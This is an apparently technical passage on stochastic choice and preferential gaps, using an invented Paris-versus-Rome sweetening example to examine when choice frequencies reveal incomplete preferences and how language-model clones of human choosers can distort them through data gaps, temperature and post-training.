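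The two definitions differ on the menu of three. Under indifference, if a person sometimes picks x over y, and sometimes picks y from a larger menu that also contains x, they must sometimes pick x from that menu too. Here the person violates this condition, because they sometimes pick plain Paris over Rome and sometimes pick Rome from the three, but never pick plain Paris from the three. Lack of strict preference requires less. A person must sometimes pick x from a menu only if, in pairs, they sometimes pick x over every option they ever pick from that menu. The person never picks plain Paris over Paris with the bonus, so they need not ever pick plain Paris from the three.

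Ok and Tserenjigmid also prove that lack of strict preference induces every version of elimination by aspects, Tversky's model in which the chooser drops options that lack a randomly chosen feature. The chooser acts as if they preferred one option to another when it has all the other's features and at least one more. Paris with the bonus has this advantage over plain Paris, but neither Paris trip has it over Rome. The model therefore yields a gap between Rome and each Paris trip, even though its chooser only goes through lists of features.

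### Why a softmax policy always passes as indifferent

Both definitions depend only on which probabilities are zero. A softmax policy with finite scores gives every option a positive probability. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that choices without zeros are trivially induced by indifference, because every option in every menu can then count as best.

For a clone with the frequencies 50%, 95% and 52%, Rome, Paris and Paris with the bonus are all equally good under the recovered preference. The result is the same for a clone that picks Paris with the bonus over Rome 95% of the time, and even for one trained on a person who chose Paris with the bonus over plain Paris in all 100 trials. Training pushes that last probability towards 1, but a softmax never reaches 1. At 99.99% the clone is still classed as indifferent, so no result it could produce would count against indifference.

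Human records have a milder form of this problem. The first chooser in the running example passes up the bonus in 5% of trials, so by the definition they are indifferent to money. Even a record with no such slips wouldn't prove that the chooser's true slip rate is zero, because a person who slips in 3% of trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without a slip.

One repair uses the order of the choice probabilities as well as which of them are zero. Ok and Tserenjigmid call choices "compatible with experimentation" if they could come from a person who has a complete preference but sometimes tries less preferred options. The options this person picks most often from a menu must be among the best in it. The person must also pick a preferred option at least as often as a less preferred one, and must prefer x to y if they pick x more often than y from every menu in which they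 ever pick y.

A softmax policy can fail this test, as Example 3.4 shows. All probabilities are positive. The person picks Rome exactly half the time against each Paris trip, but picks Paris with the bonus more often than plain Paris, whether or not Rome is also available. The two ties mean that Rome is as good as either Paris trip, so the Paris trips must be equally good. But choosing Paris with the bonus more often means that the person prefers it to plain Paris. No complete preference satisfies both requirements.

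This argument works only if the ties are exact. Suppose Paris with the bonus is chosen over Rome 52% of the time instead of 50%, and is also the most popular of the three trips. The choices are then compatible with the preference of someone who ranks Paris with the bonus first and is indifferent between Paris and Rome. A two-point shift, which Georgescu-Roegen thought natural, is enough to remove the contradiction. No experiment can establish an exact tie either, since 50 picks out of 100 are consistent with any true frequency between about 40% and 60%.

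### Treating 95% as always

The other repair is to ignore rare choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, take up a method that Peter Fishburn proposed in 1978. It keeps every option that a person picks at least λ times as often as the most popular option in the menu, and treats the rest as never picked. The cut-off λ lies between 0 and 1. In the choice between the two Paris trips, the person picks the less popular trip 5/95, or 0.05, times as often as the other. In the choice between Rome and Paris with the bonus, the ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. The cut-off then determines what the pairwise choices reveal:

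| Cut-off λ | Chooser with 50%, 95%, 52% | Chooser with 50%, 95%, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | indifferent among all three | indifferent among all three |
| 0.06 to 0.92 | gap between Rome and each Paris trip | prefers Paris with the bonus, indifferent between the others |
| 0.93 or more | prefers Paris with the bonus, indifferent between the others | prefers Paris with the bonus, indifferent between the others |

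A wide range of cut-offs separates the two choosers, and the method works equally well on a clone's probabilities because it no longer needs zeros. But it assumes that a 5% frequency reflects slips and a 48% frequency does not, which is easy to accept with these invented figures but would be much less clear with a frequency of 20%. Ok and Tserenjigmid see no reason in advance to adopt any particular value of λ, since the right one may depend on how much time people have or how noisy the setting is, and they work with all values at once. When discussing a model in which people sometimes pick at random, they also warn that there is no reason to regard such picks as mistakes once they become frequent.

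A cut-off can also create gaps where there are none. Suppose a single-score model gives three options scores of 0, 1 and 2. Under the logistic curve, each option has a 73% chance of being chosen over the one just below it, and the top option has an 88% chance of being chosen over the bottom one. With a cut-off of 0.2, the top option counts as preferred to the bottom one, but the middle option counts as having a gap with each of the others. Yet the model ranks all three options, and its choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, whereas the pattern that marks a gap violates it.

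The same thing can happen without a cut-off if errors are limited in size. In an example from Ok and Tserenjigmid, three options have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and each gets an independent error of plus or minus 0.7 with equal probability. The lowest option is chosen over the middle one only if its error is positive and the other's is negative, since 1.7 exceeds 1.3. This happens in a quarter of trials, and the middle option is chosen over the highest equally often. The lowest option is never chosen over the highest, because 1.7 is less than 2.3. The choices therefore rule out indifference and fit a preference with gaps, though the chooser has a complete ranking and only misjudges it.

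Suppose the highest option is Paris with the bonus, the middle one is Rome and the lowest is plain Paris. The zeros are then in the same places as in Example 3.2(c), but the bonus raises the frequency of picking Paris over Rome from 25% to 75%. A test that uses the frequencies can distinguish this person, who responds strongly to the bonus, from someone who doesn't respond at all, but one that uses only the zeros can't.

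Ok and Tserenjigmid describe their definitions as "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions for the motives they are named after, and suggest that "being possibly induced by indifference" might be a better name. A person who picks x over y 99% of the time passes the test for indifference, but Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that this person prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood.

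### Four explanations of the same frequencies

Using the full frequencies avoids confusing the last two choosers, but it still doesn't identify a preferential gap, because at least four kinds of chooser produce frequencies of 50%, 95% and 52%.

The obvious candidate is a person with a preferential gap who picks arbitrarily. They take whichever city comes to mind, and the bonus makes Paris come to mind slightly more often.

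A population in which nobody has a gap can produce the same figures. Suppose that everyone has a firm ranking of the three trips, in these proportions:

| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Paris with bonus, Paris, Rome | 47.5% |
| Rome, Paris with bonus, Paris | 45.5% |
| Paris with bonus, Rome, Paris | 2% |
| Paris, Paris with bonus, Rome | 2.5% |
| Rome, Paris, Paris with bonus | 2.5% |

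The first three groups, which together make up 95% of people, prefer Paris with the bonus to plain Paris. The last two groups, who would rather not have the money, represent mistaken choices. Half the people rank plain Paris above Rome, and 52% rank Paris with the bonus above Rome. The bonus changes the choice between cities for only 2% of people, because nearly everyone else strongly prefers one city. If a researcher pools this population's choices, the typical member seems unable to decide.

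The table can also describe one person whose tastes fluctuate, if its shares are of occasions instead of people. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), use the same formula for both cases. The probability of picking x over y is the total probability of all the rankings that put x above y, whether they belong to different people or to one person at different times. Their example is an academic who always chooses the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings in turn, so her choices vary from day to day and form a cycle in the aggregate, but on any given day she has a complete ranking by distance.

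For up to five options, a simple condition determines whether forced choices between pairs fit some mixture of complete rankings. For any three options x, y and z,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

If x is Paris with the bonus, y is plain Paris and z is Rome, the left side is 0.95 + 0.50 − 0.52 = 0.93. The other ways of assigning the trips give either 0.93 or 0.07, so the condition holds. In the textbook case, where the bonus always wins against plain Paris and makes no difference against Rome, the left side is 1 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 1, which is still allowed. It would exceed 1 only if the bonus made people less likely to pick Paris over Rome. So some mixture of people or moods without gaps can account for even perfect insensitivity to sweetening.

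Experiments seldom rule out such mixtures. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed 107 sets of choices, pooled across participants, from studies of intransitive choice. Only 12 violated the conditions for a mixture of complete rankings, and only 4 of those violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. This doesn't show that the participants had complete rankings, because a forced choice doesn't let people report indifference or a lack of preference. Regenwetter and colleagues assumed complete rankings to match the form of the data, but they think it unrealistic to exclude indifference or a lack of preference when people choose between gambles with complicated trade-offs.

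The fourth chooser has complete and stable preferences but finds Paris and Rome hard to compare. Suppose that the two trips are worth exactly the same to this person, that the bonus is worth $50, and that the person estimates the difference in value each time they choose. The error in this estimate is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1,000 when they compare the two cities but only $30 when they compare the two Paris trips. The bonus is therefore 0.05 standard deviations in the comparison with Rome, which gives a frequency of 52%, and 1.67 standard deviations in the comparison with plain Paris, which gives 95%. This is a case of the moderate utility model, with the standard deviation of the error as the distance between options. If errors grow with the difficulty of a comparison, the frequencies 50%, 95% and 52% are therefore consistent with indifference between Paris and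 Rome.

### Conditioning on earlier choices

Pooled frequencies don't show which choices came from the same person. Suppose each person first chooses between Paris and Rome, and later between Paris with the bonus and Rome. The researcher can then count how many of the people who took Rome the first time take Paris the second time.

In a population with firm tastes, everyone who took Paris without the bonus will also take it with the bonus. They are half of all people. Let q be the share who switch to Paris among the half who took Rome. The overall frequency is 52%, so

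0.52 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × q, which gives q = 0.04

The 4% are the people for whom Rome lies between the two Paris trips. If people with firm tastes also make mistakes independently in 5% of their choices, the figure rises to about 13%. If people have a gap and pick arbitrarily each time, their first choice doesn't affect their second, and the figure is 52%. A few dozen people would usually be enough to distinguish these predictions.

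But the comparison separates choices that persist from choices that people make afresh, and any of the explanations can come in a version that persists. A person with a gap may settle on Rome arbitrarily and then stay with it. They may even have a reason to, since someone who gives up Paris with the bonus for Rome, and later Rome for plain Paris, has lost the bonus for nothing. A mood may last through both choices. A person who overestimates Rome by $400 may make the same error next time, in which case a bonus of $50 won't change their choice. The predictions, without slips in the choices between cities, are:

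| Explanation | Paris with bonus over Rome, among those who earlier took Rome over Paris |
|---|---|
| Gap, new arbitrary pick each time | 52% |
| Gap, stays with the earlier pick | about 4% |
| Firm tastes that differ between people | 4% |
| Fluctuating tastes, new mood each time | 52% |
| Fluctuating tastes, same mood both times | 4% |
| Complete preferences, new error each time | 52% |
| Complete preferences, same error both times | 4% |

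A result near 52% would be strong evidence against firm tastes, but it would not distinguish arbitrary picks within a preferential gap from changing moods or fresh errors of judgment. A result near 4% would rule out fresh arbitrary picks, but it would not distinguish a person with a gap who repeats past picks from one who simply prefers Rome. Because a gap is compatible with both results, neither can confirm it or rule it out.

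The design of an experiment can help distinguish preference from memory of an earlier choice. In the 1969 experiment that Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyze, Amos Tversky showed each participant every pair of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between so that participants wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Under such conditions, a person who stays with Rome only because they remember picking it might start to vary, while a person who prefers Rome would keep picking it. But someone who picks Rome as a fixed policy would still look like someone who prefers it.

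Results between 4% and 52% are harder to interpret. A figure of 28% would result if half the people had firm tastes and the other half picked arbitrarily, but also if everyone had moods that carried over to the second choice half the time and otherwise started afresh. A third choice can separate these cases. If each person chooses between plain Paris and Rome three times, 37.5% would take Rome the first two times under either explanation. But 31% would take it all three times in the mixed population, compared with 28% if everyone had moods.

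What an unrestricted clone learns from such records depends on its input. If the input includes the person's earlier choice, the clone can learn that people with firm tastes who took Rome choose Paris with the bonus over Rome 4% of the time, while people who pick afresh do so 52% of the time. If the input describes only the two options, it learns 52% for both groups. A clone of the population with firm tastes could then take Rome over Paris on one draw and would still take Paris with the bonus over Rome about half the time on the next. Almost nobody in that population would make those two choices.

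### Recovering types of people from pooled choices

A researcher who has only pooled frequencies might still hope to estimate how many people are of each kind. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, work out when this is possible. They suppose that a population consists of a few types, each with its own probabilities of picking the various options from a menu. The observed share of each option is then

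p(k) = M(k, 1)π(1) + M(k, 2)π(2) + … + M(k, r)π(r)

where p(k) is the share of all people who pick option k, π(t) is the share of people who are of type t, and M(k, t) is the probability that a person of type t picks option k. The types can also be states of one person at different times. The researcher must know in advance which options each type never picks, as vegans never pick meat.

According to the main theorem, if one can assign every type a different option that it sometimes picks, the pooled choices identify the shares of the types for almost all values of the probabilities in M. If there is only one such assignment, they identify the shares for all values. If there is no such assignment, the pooled choices never identify the shares.

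The trips fail this condition. Suppose people who prefer Paris, people who prefer Rome, and people who have a gap between the two all choose from the menu of three trips. Slips aside, nobody picks plain Paris when Paris with the bonus is available. That leaves only two options for three types of people, so the types cannot each have their own. A split of 52% for Paris with the bonus and 48% for Rome could mean that everyone has a gap or that nobody does, and more data of the same kind would not show how many people have one.

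Even where the condition holds, knowing which options each type never picks is not enough to calculate the types' shares of the population. It guarantees that only one set of shares fits once each type's choice probabilities are known, and the proof of the theorem takes those probabilities as given. Suppose some people always pick the better of two options, others sometimes pick the worse one, and 20% of all picks go to the worse option. If the second group picks it half the time, they make up 40% of the population. If they pick it 80% of the time, they make up 25%.

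Kops and colleagues need three choices from each person to recover the probabilities as well. Their result uses the joint frequencies of these choices, meaning the share of people who made each possible sequence of picks. They show that two occasions are not enough and that three can be, if the types differ sufficiently in what they may pick. The result also assumes that the shares of the types stay constant and that, within a type, choices on different occasions are independent.

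For the trips, a direct calculation shows what the third occasion adds. Suppose that each person chooses between plain Paris and Rome three times, that people with firm tastes never switch, and that the others pick independently with the same probabilities each time. Everyone who switches at least once must then belong to the second group. If 30% switch and the numbers who took Paris once and twice are equal, the people in this group pick each city half the time. A quarter of them will have picked the same city three times by luck, so the 30% who switched are three quarters of the group, and the group is 40% of the population. With only two choices, the researcher can't tell how strongly the group leans towards one city. If 20% switch, the group might again be 40% of the population with no leaning, or about half the population with a 72% chance of picking Paris. (The general theorem doesn't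 cover this example, since for three types it requires at least eight options across the three occasions, and here there are six. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the assumption that people with firm tastes never switch makes up for the missing options.)

The 40% are people who pick afresh each time, for whatever reason, including indifferent people who toss a coin, people whose moods change, and some people with a gap. The calculation assumes that people in this group choose independently each time, so it excludes people with a gap who stay with their first pick and counts them as having firm tastes.

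Kops and colleagues apply their method to incomplete preferences in a case more favorable than Paris and Rome. Everyone shares one underlying ranking of the options from best to worst, but people differ in how far apart two options must be before they can tell which is better. With four options, the most discerning type always picks the best. The next type picks from the top two, the one after that from the top three, and the least discerning from all four. There is then exactly one way to assign each type a different option that it might pick, so the theorem applies in its strongest form. But no two people in this population rank Paris and Rome in opposite orders, which is the disagreement that makes pooled choices look like a gap. The model also treats options that are too close to distinguish as "incomparable or indifferent", without separating the two. It identifies the shares of people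 who can't rank certain options, and those shares would be the same if all of those people were indifferent.

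## Calculations: how data, training and sampling can lose the pattern

A policy that reads both options together can represent the frequencies 50%, 95% and 52%, but it may not choose with those frequencies when used. The records may lack the comparisons that matter, the error from losing the pattern may be too small to affect which model a developer picks, and the method of sampling choices from the policy can change their frequencies. The calculations below use the invented chooser from the Paris and Rome example, so their numbers don't estimate how people behave.

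### Pairs that are missing from the records

Suppose the records contain thousands of choices between Paris and Rome but none that involve a bonus. The log-likelihood then has no term for A+ against A or for A+ against B, so any choice probabilities for those comparisons fit the records equally well. The policy's probabilities for them depend entirely on how its network generalizes from other descriptions.

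Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and "Paris with $50" is a very similar description to "Paris". Write g(i, j) for the policy's log-odds of picking i over j, and suppose that adding the bonus to one description changes g by at most ε:

|g(A+, B) − g(A, B)| ≤ ε and |g(A+, A) − g(A, A)| ≤ ε

The log-odds g(A, B) are 0 because people split evenly between the cities. The log-odds g(A, A) are also 0 because a policy that ignores the order of the options must split evenly between two identical trips. With ε = 0.08, the policy picks A+ between 48% and 52% of the time in both comparisons. This is about right against Rome but far too low against plain Paris, where the person picks A+ 95% of the time. Matching that 95% would require an ε of at least 2.94, and the bound would then allow the policy to pick A+ anywhere from 5% to 95% of the time against Rome.

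Smoothness therefore makes a clone insensitive to sweetening whether or not the person was. A clone of an indifferent chooser, trained on the same incomplete records, would also pick A+ over B about half the time. This is another reason to test the clone on A+ against A, because a clone that also picks A+ only about half the time there has not learned what the bonus is worth.

Related records can help only partly. Suppose people choose a trip with a $500 bonus over the same trip without it 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.60). A policy that interpolates linearly between log-odds of 0 for no bonus and 4.60 for $500 gives a $50 bonus log-odds of 0.46, or a 61% chance of being chosen. The person's rate is much higher, at 95%, because they only have to notice which of two otherwise identical trips comes with money.

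If the records also include $50 bonuses on hotels and concert tickets, always compared with the same item without the bonus, the network might learn that the item with more money wins 95% of the time. But those records also fit a simpler rule, in which $50 adds 2.94 to the log-odds whatever the alternative. That rule predicts that people will choose the option with the bonus over Rome 95% of the time. Only comparisons between two different items, one with the bonus, can show which rule people follow. Without them, a clone can fail to reproduce people's preferential gaps, or be insensitive to bonuses that do affect people's choices.

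One response is to build more structure into the model. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found that economic models predicted choices between lotteries in new domains more reliably than two popular black-box algorithms did. A moderate utility model might have the same advantage on sweetened trips. But it has to be the right structure, because the logit model also makes definite predictions for missing pairs and gets this pattern wrong.

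### A loss too small to notice

Even if the records do contain sweetened comparisons, there may be few of them. The cost of getting them wrong is easy to calculate for the symmetric example, in which both cities come with and without the bonus. The best single-score fit there gives 73.5% to every comparison between a trip with the bonus and one without it. If people pick an option with frequency f and the model gives it probability q, the model's average log-likelihood per choice falls short of the best possible value by

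D(f, q) = f log(f/q) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0.160 for comparisons where the human choice rate is 95% and 0.105 for those where it is 52%, an average of 0.13 nats per sweetened comparison. If such comparisons make up 1% of the data and the two models predict the rest equally well, the average increase in loss is 0.0013 nats per choice.

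Developers often select models by held-out loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood on choices kept out of training. Here, a flexible policy would have a held-out loss of 0.6000 and a single-score model 0.6013, which are equal when rounded to two decimals. Slight overfitting could reverse the order. If the flexible policy predicted 53% for ordinary pairs on which people split evenly, while the single-score model correctly predicted 50%, the flexible policy's loss would be 0.0018 nats higher on each of those pairs. They make up 99% of the data, so the developer would select the single-score model, which can't represent the gap.

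A test set must also be fairly large to reveal the difference. If the models agree on every ordinary pair, 5,000 held-out choices contain about 50 informative ones, and the expected advantage of the flexible policy is only about two standard errors. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) studies a related method, which predicts each observation from all the others, and finds that its uncertainty estimates can perform poorly when two models make similar predictions or there are few observations. Both conditions hold here. A developer who cares about the pattern should compute the loss on sweetened pairs separately, where the difference is 0.13 nats and errors on ordinary pairs don't affect it.

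Matching the overall amount of randomness in people's choices doesn't preserve the pattern either. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) adjusts the randomness of simulated choosers until the average probability of their top choice matches the 67.8% estimated from human judgments. In the Paris and Rome example, people pick the more popular option 95% of the time in half of the sweetened comparisons and 52% in the other half. The single-score model predicts 73.5% for every comparison, so it matches the average exactly without reproducing the difference between the two halves.

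### How many choices it takes

The number of choices needed depends heavily on the question. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, treats the problem of testing whether a proportion differs from a fixed value, using the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the true frequency is p₁ instead of p₀, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the approximation requires

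n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Distinguishing a choice frequency of 95% from one of 50% takes seven choices by the formula, but the approximation is poor for such small numbers. An exact binomial calculation gives nine, so ten is a safe round figure. Distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 choices by the formula.

| What the researcher wants to show | Choices needed |
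|---|---|
| A+ beats A more than half the time, if the true figure is 95% | about 10 |
| A+ beats B less than 95% of the time, if the true figure is 52% | about 6 |
| A+ beats B more than half the time, if the true figure is 52% | about 4,900 |
| A+ beats B between 48% and 52% of the time, if the true figure is 50% | about 5,400 |
| A+ beats B between 49% and 51% of the time, if the true figure is 50% | about 21,400 |

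A researcher needs very little data to distinguish the chooser with the mark of a gap from the indifferent chooser, but a great deal to find out whether the bonus has a slight effect against Rome or none. Since no experiment can establish an exact tie, the researcher can only put a bound on the effect, as in the last two rows, and halving the bound requires four times as many choices.

These counts also assume that A is known to be chosen over B 50% of the time. If the researcher has to estimate that frequency too, detecting a rise from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 choices for each of the two pairs. Nobody will choose carefully between Paris and Rome that many times, so the researcher has to pool choices across people or pairs, which makes the result ambiguous.

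A clone doesn't have this limitation, because anyone with access to its probabilities can read them directly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) does this for language models that pick numbers. It adds up the exact probability of every way of writing each number, so its main measurement doesn't depend on sample size. But a clone's exact probabilities can still be imprecise estimates of how often people choose each option. If the clone learned the pair from 100 human choices, the recorded frequency has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, however many decimals the clone's probability has.

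### The curve over growing bonuses

Offering Paris with bonuses of increasing size and plotting how often people pick it over Rome may be a better test than offering a single small bonus. For a chooser with a gap, the curve might stay flat and then rise once the bonus is large enough for them to prefer Paris. For someone with complete preferences who finds the cities hard to compare, the curve should rise slightly from the first cent, because even one cent makes Paris the better trip and so changes a few of their choices.

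The table compares two invented choosers. One has a preferential gap and picks arbitrarily until the bonus reaches a threshold, which varies uniformly between $200 and $1,400 across occasions. The other, described earlier, is indifferent between the cities but misjudges the difference in their value, with errors that have a standard deviation of $1,000.

| Bonus on the Paris trip | Gap with a varying threshold | Hard comparison |
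|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| $50 | 50% | 52% |
| $100 | 50% | 54% |
| $200 | 50% | 58% |
| $500 | 63% | 69% |
| $1,000 | 83% | 84% |
| $1,400 | 100% | 92% |

The curves are nearly the same at $1,000, and at $50 it would take thousands of choices to tell them apart. At $200, where they differ by eight points, about 310 choices are enough. The most informative bonus is therefore the largest still in the flat stretch. Since nobody knows in advance where that stretch ends, the experiment needs several bonus sizes, with a few hundred choices at each. It should also offer Paris with each bonus against plain Paris, to confirm that people notice small sums. Finally, it should add the same bonuses to Rome, since the flat stretch should extend in both directions.

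A baseline away from 50% would make the test easier to interpret. If a person with a gap picks Paris 60% of the time because it comes to mind first, the curve stays at 60% across the whole gap, whereas a normal error curve passes through 60% at only one point.

A flat stretch would count against normally distributed errors, but it wouldn't prove that there is a gap. Strong moods, or strong tastes that differ between people, would also produce a flat stretch. A rise from the first cent doesn't rule out a gap either, because a bonus can influence an arbitrary pick.

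A clone may change the shape of the curve. Suppose it is trained on choices by the person with the gap, but only at bonuses of $0, $500 and $1,000. If it draws a straight line in log-odds between the first two points, it predicts that the person will choose Paris 52.6% of the time at $100, when the actual rate was 50%. The clone's curve now slopes where the person's was flat, so the clone looks like someone who finds the cities hard to compare.

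### Temperature and greedy choice

Even a perfectly trained clone can lose the pattern when a program draws choices from it. Most of these programs have a setting called temperature, which divides the log-odds before the draw. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the policy's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the likelier option even more likely, and in the limit at zero the program always takes the most probable option, which is called greedy choice.

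At 52%, the log-odds of A+ over B are 0.08. A temperature of 0.1 turns this into 0.8, or 69%.

| Temperature | A over B | A+ over A | A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 81% | 51% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.7% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 50% | nearly 100% | 69% |
| 0.027 | 50% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| greedy | tie | 100% | 100% |

Under greedy choice the policy acts as if it strictly preferred Paris with the bonus to Rome, even though its stored probabilities still contain the pattern. Greedy choice also breaks the tie between plain Paris and Rome, since a trained network hardly ever gives two different options exactly equal probabilities. If plain Paris has 49.9%, the policy always picks Rome over plain Paris and always picks Paris with the bonus over Rome, as would someone who slightly prefers Rome but for whom the bonus outweighs that preference.

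Chance can also determine the direction of the apparent preference. If a person's true frequency of choosing Paris with the bonus is 52%, there is about a 31% chance that they choose it fewer than 50 times in 100. A greedy clone that fits such a record would pick Rome every time.

A low temperature can be useful. *Transcendence* (2024) describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts a model imitates, and shows that the model can outperform every one of them if the vote finds the best action. This helps when the experts make independent mistakes about a question with a right answer. If the 48% who pick Rome simply like it better, the vote discards their preference without correcting any mistake.

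Some sampling settings can sharpen the contrast. In top-p sampling, the program keeps only the smallest set of most probable options whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it always picks Paris with the bonus over plain Paris, because Paris with the bonus has a probability of 95% on its own. In any choice between the cities, it keeps both options. The frequencies become 50%, 100% and 52%, a clearer contrast than in the person's own choices. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* points out that a tally of sampled answers reflects both the model's own distribution and the sampling program's changes to it. Reports of a clone's choice frequencies should therefore include the sampling settings.

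### Further training

A language model's initial training produces a base model, which imitates text. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions and to write responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. This post-training can change choice frequencies in a way that temperature can't.

A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes reward minus a penalty for straying from the original policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum, which multiplies each option's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here R is the option's reward and β the weight of the penalty. In log-odds,

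new log-odds(i over j) = old log-odds(i over j) + (R(i) − R(j)) / β

Suppose both Paris trips get a reward 0.1 higher than Rome, perhaps because raters like how the model writes about Paris. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of choosing each Paris trip over Rome rise by 1, so plain Paris wins 73% of the time and Paris with the bonus 75%. With β = 0.02, both win more than 99% of the time. The bonus still makes little difference against Rome, but the choices are no longer evenly split and look like a firm preference for Paris. Lowering the temperature would have left an exact 50% split unchanged.

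*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximizing expected reward. The penalty only opposes this pressure. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This preserves variety, but if each trip has one fixed reward, the result is again a single-score model, which can't represent a preferential gap.

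Instruction tuning can greatly change how a model makes simple random choices. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models 200 times to produce one outcome from a stated distribution. For a fair coin, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B missed the even split by 5 percentage points and the instruction-tuned version by 41. For Mistral-7B, tuning raised the error from 11 points to 34. On a 70/30 split, however, the tuned Llama model did better than its base version.

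Across five distributions, the average error of another model, OLMo-2, rose with each stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.321, 0.411 and then 0.442. Error here is total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Additional training does not by itself explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code had an error of 0.168, slightly below its base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.540.

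Raising the temperature was not a practical fix. In GPT-4o, the log-odds between the two most likely answers exceeded 14 on some targets. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split would then take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2. When they asked the same model to state the distribution instead of drawing from it, the average error was only 0.03. Researchers might therefore learn more by asking such a model what share of people would pick each trip than by asking it to choose a trip many times.

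In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) show that a two-point difference can reverse a model's answers. They asked eight language models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. At a requested 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1". Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum of 2 made essentially no difference. If a model that behaves this way were told that people pick Paris with the bonus 52% of the time and asked to do the same, it would pick it every time.

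Those tests use stated probabilities, whereas cloning concerns frequencies that a model has to learn or predict. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions at predicting how groups of people answered multiple-choice questions. Tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agreed and worsened them where answers were widely spread. The effect changed from helpful to harmful at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. With two options, that is a split of about 76 to 24. The choice between the two Paris trips, at 95%, is in the range where tuning helped on average, and the choice between Paris with the bonus and Rome, at 52%, is in the range where it hurt. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but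 asked the tuned models to state theirs.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) scored models by the log-likelihood of individual human responses, which is also what behavioral cloning optimizes. On a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from psychological experiments, nearly every post-trained model predicted worse than its base model. The average deficit for instruction-tuned models was 0.11 standard deviations, and in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The post-trained models' most likely answers also matched the human response less often, which would not have happened if post-training had only made the models more deterministic. A higher temperature alone would therefore not restore the base model's predictions.

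Other measures, such as correlation, can fail to show the damage. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) scored models by the correlation between predicted and human choices, which doesn't penalize a model for exaggerating. It found that base models predicted human decisions better than post-trained ones in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with several rounds, while post-trained models did better on choices between two lotteries, by 2.2 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the clone's frequencies of 50%, nearly 100% and 69% still have a correlation of 0.94 with the person's 50%, 95% and 52%.

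How much variety a model loses depends on its training data as well as the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed several versions of Olmo 3 through their training and measured how much the meaning of 16 answers to the same prompt varied. Supervised training on reasoning examples from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and training on broader data removed 38%. A version that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Part of the loss was useful because it came from dropping wrong answers, but that benefit doesn't apply to a choice between Paris and Rome, which has no wrong answer.

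Further training can also repair the frequencies. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on requests for random numbers from named distributions. One version of the training data gave the full target distribution. The other gave a single number drawn from it in each example, so training on it is behavioral cloning with a random number generator in place of a person. Both versions typically cut the error on new distributions by a factor of two to four, but the single-draw version needed about ten times as many updates. Some models became worse at arithmetic reasoning.

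## Experiments: how often people pick a slightly improved option

The hypothetical traveler takes Paris with a bonus over plain Paris 95% of the time, and over Rome 52% of the time. In experiments, when the alternative is hard to compare, people usually respond to an improvement more than this traveler does but less than an indifferent chooser would. Perhaps the earliest demonstration in economics, according to He and Natenzon, was published by John Chipman in 1960. The clearest figures come from later work on rectangles and lotteries.

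### Rectangles and lotteries

In 1969 Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked them to pick the one with the larger area. He and Natenzon describe the results for three of these rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates picked each half the time. The third was slightly larger and similar in shape to one of the other two. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the other, although the difference in area was the same.

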